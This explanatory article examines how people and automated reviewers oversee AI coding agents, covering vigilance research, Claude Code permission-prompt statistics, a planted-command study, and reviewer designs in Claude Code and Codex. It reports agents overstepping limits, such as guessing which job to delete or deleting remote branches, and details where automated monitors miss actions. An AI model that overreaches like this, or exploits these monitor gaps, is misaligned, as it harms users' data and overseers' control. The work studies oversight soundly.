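# How human review of AI agents moves from approving actions to evaluating results

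## Human review and layered defence explained

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Human review of agents means that a person examines what an agent intends to do, is doing or has done, and can act on what they find. Often, the agent must stop and ask permission before each risky step. Agents now take far more steps than a person can examine one at a time, so developers have begun to let software grant routine permissions and have people judge plans, exceptional cases and finished work. Whether this makes agents safer or less safe depends on what problems people can catch in each of these, and psychologists have studied versions of that question since the 1940s.

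### One coding task, from instruction to release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop notices that the checkout accepts expired discount codes, and tells an agent to fix it. The agent reads the relevant files and writes a plan to add a date check, write a test for it, and run all the tests. The programmer can review the plan before anything has changed, when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct. But a plan only predicts what the agent will do, and it can leave out important consequences. The programmer can't tell from "run all the tests" that in this shop the tests write to the live customer database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers still treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

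Next the agent proposes a command that deletes old discount records so that the tests start from a clean state. If the product asks the programmer for permission, this is action approval, in which a person permits or refuses a single step before the agent takes it. The programmer sees the exact command, but perhaps not which database it will affect.

As the agent works, it leaves a trace, a record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. The programmer can watch the trace and interrupt the agent. But the trace is long and grows quickly, and the stated reasoning does not always match what drove the agent's actions.

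The agent then opens a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review before they join the main code. A colleague reads the changes, tries them out, and decides whether to accept them. Once they are accepted, the shop releases the new version. A week later, an engineer reading the server logs finds that the checkout refuses valid codes for the last few hours of their final day, because the new check uses the wrong time zone. All the tests had passed. An error that passes the available checks and gives no visible sign is called a silent defect. The colleague and the engineer are both doing result evaluation, in which a person judges what the agent has produced or done, after one step or a whole task.

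A human is "in the loop" when the system waits for a person's decision, as it does at the permission prompt. A human is "on the loop" when the system keeps running while a person watches and can intervene, as the programmer does with the trace. (Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" more loosely, for almost any active human role in a system's operation, including labelling data.) A compulsory review of the pull request also puts a person in the loop, because the code cannot be merged into the main code without that person's decision. So a company can stop approving individual actions and still make the agent's work wait for a human.

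As a task goes on, the human reviewer has more evidence but less power to prevent harm. Someone who reviews the plan before the agent starts can change any part of it, but knows little about what will happen. An engineer who reads the logs afterwards can know a great deal, but can only repair the damage, and some damage, such as the deletion of a record with no backup, can't be repaired.

### Safeguards in layers

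Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop a failure another has missed. The safeguards around an agent do different things, so it matters which ones a company relies on.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that prevents harm by limiting which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. If the shop's sandbox has no connection to the live database, the agent cannot delete customer records there, even if nobody is watching. But a sandbox excludes only what somebody thought to exclude, so it would not stop the time-zone mistake, which consists entirely of permitted edits to permitted files.

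A reviewer decides whether an agent's proposed action can go ahead. The reviewer may be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a separate model that takes the place of a human approver. An automated reviewer can also pass a doubtful case to a person, which is called escalation. Unlike a sandbox, a reviewer can consider context, for example by allowing an agent to delete test records but not customers' records. This takes judgement, so the reviewer can make mistakes.

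Logs let people find a failure after it has started, limit how long it lasts and work out what to undo, but they don't prevent it.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent. But if both rely on the same misleading summary written by the agent, they may miss the same actions, in which case the pair lets through 20%, as many as one reviewer alone.

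### Catch rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

Imagine that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are truly harmful, and that a reviewer judges every one.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer lets through, here 1 out of 10, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly stops, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%.

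These are good figures, and yet the reviewer raised 109 alarms of which only 9 were real. Eleven alarms in twelve were false. The cause is the rarity of harm. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in a thousand, false alarms on 1% of the harmless actions far outnumber real alarms on 90% of the harmful ones. Catching every harmful action would hardly help, since only 10 of 110 alarms would be real. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. If the agent misbehaved once in every ten actions, 91% of the same reviewer's alarms would be real.

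People who defend computer networks already work with such odds. They must investigate large numbers of automated alerts one by one, and most are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Someone who receives the escalations from the reviewer in the table would learn within a day that the right answer is nearly always "allow". Even a diligent person can develop approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from being asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. Permission prompts in coding tools are a well-known source of it.

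Overall accuracy is also misleading when bad actions are rare. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 actions unread would be right 99.9% of the time, against 99.0% for the careful one, despite a catch rate of zero. In real use nobody has the full table, because the organisation sees what its reviewers stopped but not what they missed until something breaks. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is to estimate the catch rate directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds.

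### What a reviewer needs

The programmer's review can stop the deletion command only if the programmer can find out which database it will affect, knows enough to see why that matters, has time to look, and has the authority to refuse the command or undo it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more formal account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives the person only what the paper calls a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and about what each intervention would do. The third is self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive to the job. The fourth is fitting intentions,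 which means wanting to reduce the risk.

Evidence and skill both belong under epistemic access. Time affects more than one condition, since a reviewer with a few seconds may fail to understand a warning, or may understand it and press the button too late. The last two conditions are easy to overlook. The programmer in the example wants the discount bug fixed, and every refusal delays that, so the person guarding against the agent's mistakes also has a reason to approve them. Accountability can also discourage reviewers from overriding the system. If overriding it means filing a report and agreeing with it does not, some reviewers will agree against their own judgement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the four conditions and concedes that designers may not be able to prevent conflicting interests, though it suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions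 more likely.

The account leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues say has to vary with the setting. It is best used as a checklist for finding the missing condition. Early evidence is discouraging about whether people monitoring a reliable machine keep up their knowledge and attention.

### Why people monitor reliable machines badly

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in the British Air Force were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his laboratory version of the job, volunteers spent about two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small regular jumps, and had to report the occasional double jump. Even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept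 of Vigilance*. People miss more targets the longer they watch, an effect researchers named the vigilance decrement.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process plants. The paper starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. That designer still leaves people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and people get little support for doing them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

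Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when something unusual goes wrong and they have to step in. Knowledge of the plant also fades. Bainbridge feared that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Somebody summoned by an alarm also lacks the feel for the current state of the process that manual operators got by arriving fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift.

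Bainbridge also argues, citing Mackworth, that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This overstates the experiments, which show a gradual decline. She concludes that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the means to judge even that. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment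 in operator training.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by scattered studies. In the following decade, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began controlled studies of what they called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

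*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simulated flight display. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so having the aid lowered the share of these events that students caught from 97% to 59%. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. They did this even though they thought the aid was fallible, guessing on average that it reported about 81% of events when it actually reported 94%.

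Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. A person and a machine together can thus outperform the person alone even while the person becomes worse at catching the machine's failures, which is the purpose of human review. An organisation that measures only overall performance will miss this decline.

In a second experiment, adding another crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid, or telling students in training that they must check the aid. Only explicit teaching about the two kinds of error helped. It reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. The result for pairs is a reason for caution about defence in depth, because both people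 saw the same aid. The participants were students with little at stake, though Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found the bias in two-person crews. Competing work also seems to matter, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence for agents in particular is still preliminary and rests partly on developers' own accounts of losing focus. They also argue that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must assess an agent's actions as it runs. That is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's results and with one of their own remedies, which is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work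 and then show the reviewer the whole batch. Bainbridge offers some support for this remedy, observing at the end of her paper that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Someone reviewing a pull request can take their time, unlike someone running a chemical process. But the reviewer still needs to know the code well enough to see what is wrong with it, and gets less practice as the agent writes more of it.

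## Approving each command in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It works in a programmer's terminal or code editor, mostly through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. When Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer, Claude Code asked users by default to approve every file write and shell command, according to the announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic now calls this setting Manual mode. On 14 August 2026 it began using the automated reviewer by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan, so people who want to approve each command increasingly have to opt in. There is some unusually direct evidence from years of prompting about how well action approval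 works, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which was moving away from the practice.

### What the prompt shows

A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a common program for running shell commands). It shows a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command, `npm test`, and the line "This command requires approval". The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to the automated reviewer; or no. If the user adds a comment to a refusal, Claude receives it as the reason and carries on. A "no" without a comment usually stops the agent's turn.

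The user has to work out everything else. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test". In the online shop described earlier, that script writes to the live customer database, but the prompt would look the same if it didn't. The description is of limited help because the agent writes it. Anthropic hides these descriptions from its automated reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but human approvers still see them.

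The user must also judge whether their instructions cover the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Either command would presumably have looked like an ordinary deletion with a definite target in a permission prompt. The user would have had to realise that the agent had guessed the target in order to refuse it.

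The rules that trigger a prompt correspond only loosely to danger. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, such as `ls`, which lists files. In Manual mode, it asks about most others. It also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters and about some pairs of harmless steps, such as changing directories and then running the version-control program git. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they produce many prompts for safe commands, and nothing in the example prompt distinguishes a routine test run from an action that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that prompts state whether an action can be reversed and how.

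### How often users approve, and how they avoid being asked

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. Anthropic does not describe the sample behind either number. The automated reviewer also became available in between, so the users still answering prompts in August may have differed from those in March.

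Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. An allow-rule names a pattern, which can be as narrow as one test command, and Claude Code runs any command that matches it without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits any command that starts Python. Such a rule also permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them over the network.

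The post does not make clear what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to switch off the safeguard. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of all users did so. Either way, a large share of users switched off a control meant to stop dangerous commands. Anthropic says that the share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

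Users can create a permission rule by clicking "don't ask again" instead of writing one. Anthropic says Claude Code saves the rule permanently for that project when it applies to a shell command, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The saved rule can cover more than the command the user approved. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a user describes clicking "don't ask again" on a first command in PowerShell, another shell, and finding that Claude Code had saved a rule covering every PowerShell command.

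Bypass mode, the most drastic option, skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot reach anything valuable. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolation, so some may have followed the recommendation.

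The 97% approval rate leaves out commands that ran without a prompt because of these workarounds, such as those that fit an allow-rule. The share of all commands that a person looked at before they ran must therefore be well below 97%. Frequent prompts also give users a reason to remove the check altogether, besides whatever people miss while answering them. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.

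### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". That may be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all proposed commands when nearly all of them are harmless.

In the notation used earlier,

share of prompts refused = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous. A user who catches every dangerous command but also refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones will refuse about 3% of prompts. A user who catches no dangerous commands and refuses 3.0% of the harmless ones will also refuse about 3%. Both users approve about 97% of prompts, but only the first stops dangerous commands. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how often real prompts are for dangerous commands, though it acknowledges that most are probably for safe,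 routine ones.

Users also have good reasons to refuse harmless commands, so a refusal rate counts corrections to the agent's work as well as safety objections. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

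Surveys measure users' attention a little more directly. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission prompts in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Both describe approval fatigue, although Salerno and colleagues note that deadlines produce the same behaviour. They warn developers against building systems that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because a tired user's approval doesn't show what they prefer.

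In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, a low average level of attention would matter less, because attention would rise when needed. Wu and colleagues found some reason to doubt this. They asked developers about seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, not reliably lower than the 67% among the rest, so being careful about code evidently doesn't make someone careful about commands.

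Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a correlation in a volunteer sample, so it does little to show that awareness causes carelessness. But it casts doubt on the idea that warning users would fix the problem, as does Skitka's finding that a general instruction to check the aid did not help students.

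All of these figures are people's own reports of their attention. Measuring what share of errors people catch requires a test with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues propose as one remedy.

### The planted command

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in the August announcement. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the test, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

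The testers refused the command 143 times and approved it 910 times. That is a catch rate of 13.6%, or a miss rate of 86.4%. With this many testers, chance alone would move the figure by only about two points in either direction. (Anthropic's automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 89%.)

The catch rate also depended on when the command appeared. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

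This looks like approval fatigue and resembles the decline Mackworth found in people watching a dial. But fatigue within the session can explain only part of the result, because even the freshest testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Perhaps years of software prompts had made approval a habit, or testers couldn't tell what the commands would do, or they assumed nothing in a test environment could matter. The study can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Giving people fewer prompts might get them back to stopping 17% of dangerous commands, which would still be a poor safeguard.

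The decline is uncertain evidence of fatigue because each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the command's position at random or how many testers were in each group. If fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers did, the late group would have caught the command less often even without fatigue.

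### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product and published it in an announcement that also contains customer endorsements. The result could still be right, and a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to advertise how badly its previous safeguard had worked. But Anthropic has not released the list of commands or the data, so readers have to trust that the commands were as "clearly dangerous" as it says, and the whole result depends on that description.

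It is also unclear how much the testers knew. The text calls them professional testers, but the caption of the accompanying chart (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*) calls them paid developers. If some of them couldn't read shell commands fluently, their failure reflects a lack of knowledge as well as attention. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they would have lacked epistemic access, which they couldn't have made up for by being more careful.

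The setting probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they grant permission more readily in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Other features of the study raised the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to behave better, and an obviously dangerous command should be easier to catch than an agent deleting the wrong job because the names looked similar. The study doesn't show whether programmers protecting their own production systems would do better than 13.6%, though I would be surprised if they did not.

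The most important number Anthropic leaves out is how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those as well, they were not distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones at all. The 3% refusal rate among ordinary Claude Code users is a rough substitute, though it comes from different people doing different work. Compared with that 3%, the 13.6% suggests that the testers had some ability to recognise danger, and the 5% late in a session suggests that they had almost none left.

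Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepted its main conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

The closest independent test gave a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions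 and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false alarm rate of about 6%.

These participants had no technical background, yet they caught more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. Several differences might explain this. Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so participants did not have to decode a command. They answered 18 prompts in a little over two minutes, too few for much fatigue to build up. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, so refusing was often right and participants had reason to keep looking. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered.

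The last difference matters a good deal because of the earlier point about rare harms. About 87% of these participants' refusals were correct. If only one action in a thousand were bad, about 1% of their refusals would be correct, and they would be unlikely to keep refusing at the same rate for long.

Yan's "overreach" was also milder than Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands, and some participants may have welcomed it. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would count as a failure of oversight. Excluding that action raises the catch rate to about 68%. But 12 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

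A second group in the experiment could set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when those rules led to overreach being referred to them, they approved 66.8% of it. They still reported a strong feeling of control, as did participants in every other group.

### Why plans may draw more scrutiny

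Claude Code users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people scrutinise other kinds of request more closely than commands, but it does not investigate why, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Users may be better equipped to judge a plan than a command. They know what they asked for, and a plan describes in ordinary language how the agent proposes to do it. To judge a command, they need to know its effects on a particular machine. Plans also arrive far less often than commands, so users have less opportunity to form a habit of approving them. Objecting to a plan immediately gets the user better work, whereas refusing a command mostly delays the work and prevents a harm that probably would not have happened. Consistent with this, a survey by Wu and colleagues found that, of eleven development activities, planning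 was the one in which the fewest developers (34%) gave their agents a high degree of independence.

Another explanation is that plans are wrong more often than commands. If an agent misread what a user wanted in a third of its plans but proposed a dangerous command only once in a thousand, equally attentive users would produce something like the rates Anthropic reports. Users who ask for a plan may also be unusually careful or have unusually difficult tasks, and some rejections may be requests for a small revision.

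People can come to scrutinize larger units of work less closely too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people reviewing pull requests written by agents and found that approval rose over time while scrutiny fell. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed appreciably, 65% became more likely to approve. The same may happen with plans once reviewing them becomes routine.

Rejecting many plans also doesn't show that users catch the dangerous ones. A programmer can send back a plan because it is too complicated, then approve a simpler version without noticing a danger like the online shop's test run. To find out, researchers would need to run an experiment like Anthropic's, planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users object to it.

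## Automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

The automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study is part of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code stops asking the user about most actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. The main difference is that Codex runs commands in a sandbox and consults its reviewer when the agent asks to do something outside it. Auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, so its reviewer may be all that stops a harmful command from running on the programmer's own machine.

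Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, opened it to all users on 10 July, and made it the default for individuals and teams five weeks later. It is now the default on every plan, except for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI has been more cautious. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, advises people to begin with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop users must turn on Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

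### How auto mode decides

Claude Code applies a fixed series of checks to each action, starting with the user's own rules, and most actions never reach the reviewer. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action run. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those that let any Python program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

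Next, Claude Code allows actions that only read or search files, and edits to files inside the project folder. It allows the edits because a programmer can inspect and undo them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project, edits to protected files and the launching of subagents (further agents that take on part of the task). The exceptions include certain tools that always prompt the user directly, and commands that would delete a critical location, such as the user's home folder. Claude Code handles those commands under separate rules.

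In the online shop, no automated reviewer would examine the date check with the wrong time zone, because it is an ordinary edit to a project file. If the programmer had previously allowed `npm test`, the test run that writes to the live database would also run without review. Anthropic offers a setting that would send that test run and nearly every other shell command to the reviewer, which adds a short wait each time.

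The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it answers. Claude Code blocks the action only if the model decides to block it again.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a file or web page. Those results can contain a prompt injection, text planted to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. A separate scanner looks for such text and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

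Without this material, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that tries to delete a job by name looked the name up or made it up. In the shop, the reviewer would not receive the contents of a test script that the agent had only read, so it might have no more information about the live database than the programmer at the prompt. When Anthropic tested other designs, adding the agent's messages and results made the reviewer worse at recognising overreach. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. More recently, Anthropic has given the reviewer selected facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the agent is sending code somewhere public.

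Much of the reviewer's work is judging whether the user has authorised an action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history; the user has to ask for that specifically. A few rules, including the one against sending private data outside the organisation, apply even if the user agrees to the action. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to deploy anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee that a limit will hold.

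When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits. In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Claude Code now refuses the action but lets Claude continue, so repeated blocks no longer end an unattended run.

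### How often auto mode is wrong

In March Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the whole reviewer. It tested both on harmless actions from its employees' use of Claude Code and on two sets of dangerous actions, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
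|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the fast filter flags, so it can release actions but can't block any that the filter allowed. It releases about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter caught. Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so adding the second stage raises the miss rate, whereas adding a safeguard in series usually lowers it.

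If one action in a thousand is dangerous, as in the earlier example, only about 1% of the fast filter's alarms would be real, compared with about 17% of the alarms that remain after the slower check. A tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve would probably drive its users back to bypass mode, where nothing catches dangerous actions.

The 17% is a rough estimate. It represents nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for an automated reviewer to catch.

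In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users are well placed to catch this mistake because they know what they meant. Anthropic says it tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

Later figures come from different tests. In the study with paid testers, the reviewer missed 11% of the commands and did no worse in longer sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week exercise with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the reviewer to the test. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary work, because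 the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Its August announcement includes no repeat of the March test on real overreach, which comes closest to measuring what a user would want to know.

### Auto-review in Codex

By default, Codex can read files, and it can edit files and run commands in its working folder, but it cannot write elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent must ask for approval to go beyond them. The request normally goes to the user, but Auto-review sends it to a second Codex agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same. If the online shop's live database were on another machine, the agent could reach it during a test run only if it asked for network access and the reviewer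 agreed.

The reviewer assesses how risky the action is and whether the user authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions where the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses any action it rates as critical. If the reviewer takes too long or gives no usable answer, the action does not run.

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. It may therefore detect that a test is about to touch customer records when Claude Code's reviewer would not. But it also sees more of the same evidence as the agent, including anything misleading. Anthropic found that such material made its own reviewer worse, but the two products use different models and instructions, so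 this finding doesn't settle which design is better.

A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. The agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

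*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how auto-review works inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3.

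The snapshot shows how much interruption Auto-review removes, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or whether any of the 7 denied ones were. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If those requests were all harmless, its false alarm rate is 0.9%, and it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests. Seven denials are therefore about what one would expect if none of the 720 actions were harmful.

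The 0.9% figure depends on the assumption that any action a user approved was harmless. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown, so some of Auto-review's apparent false alarms may have been correct refusals of actions that users should not have approved.

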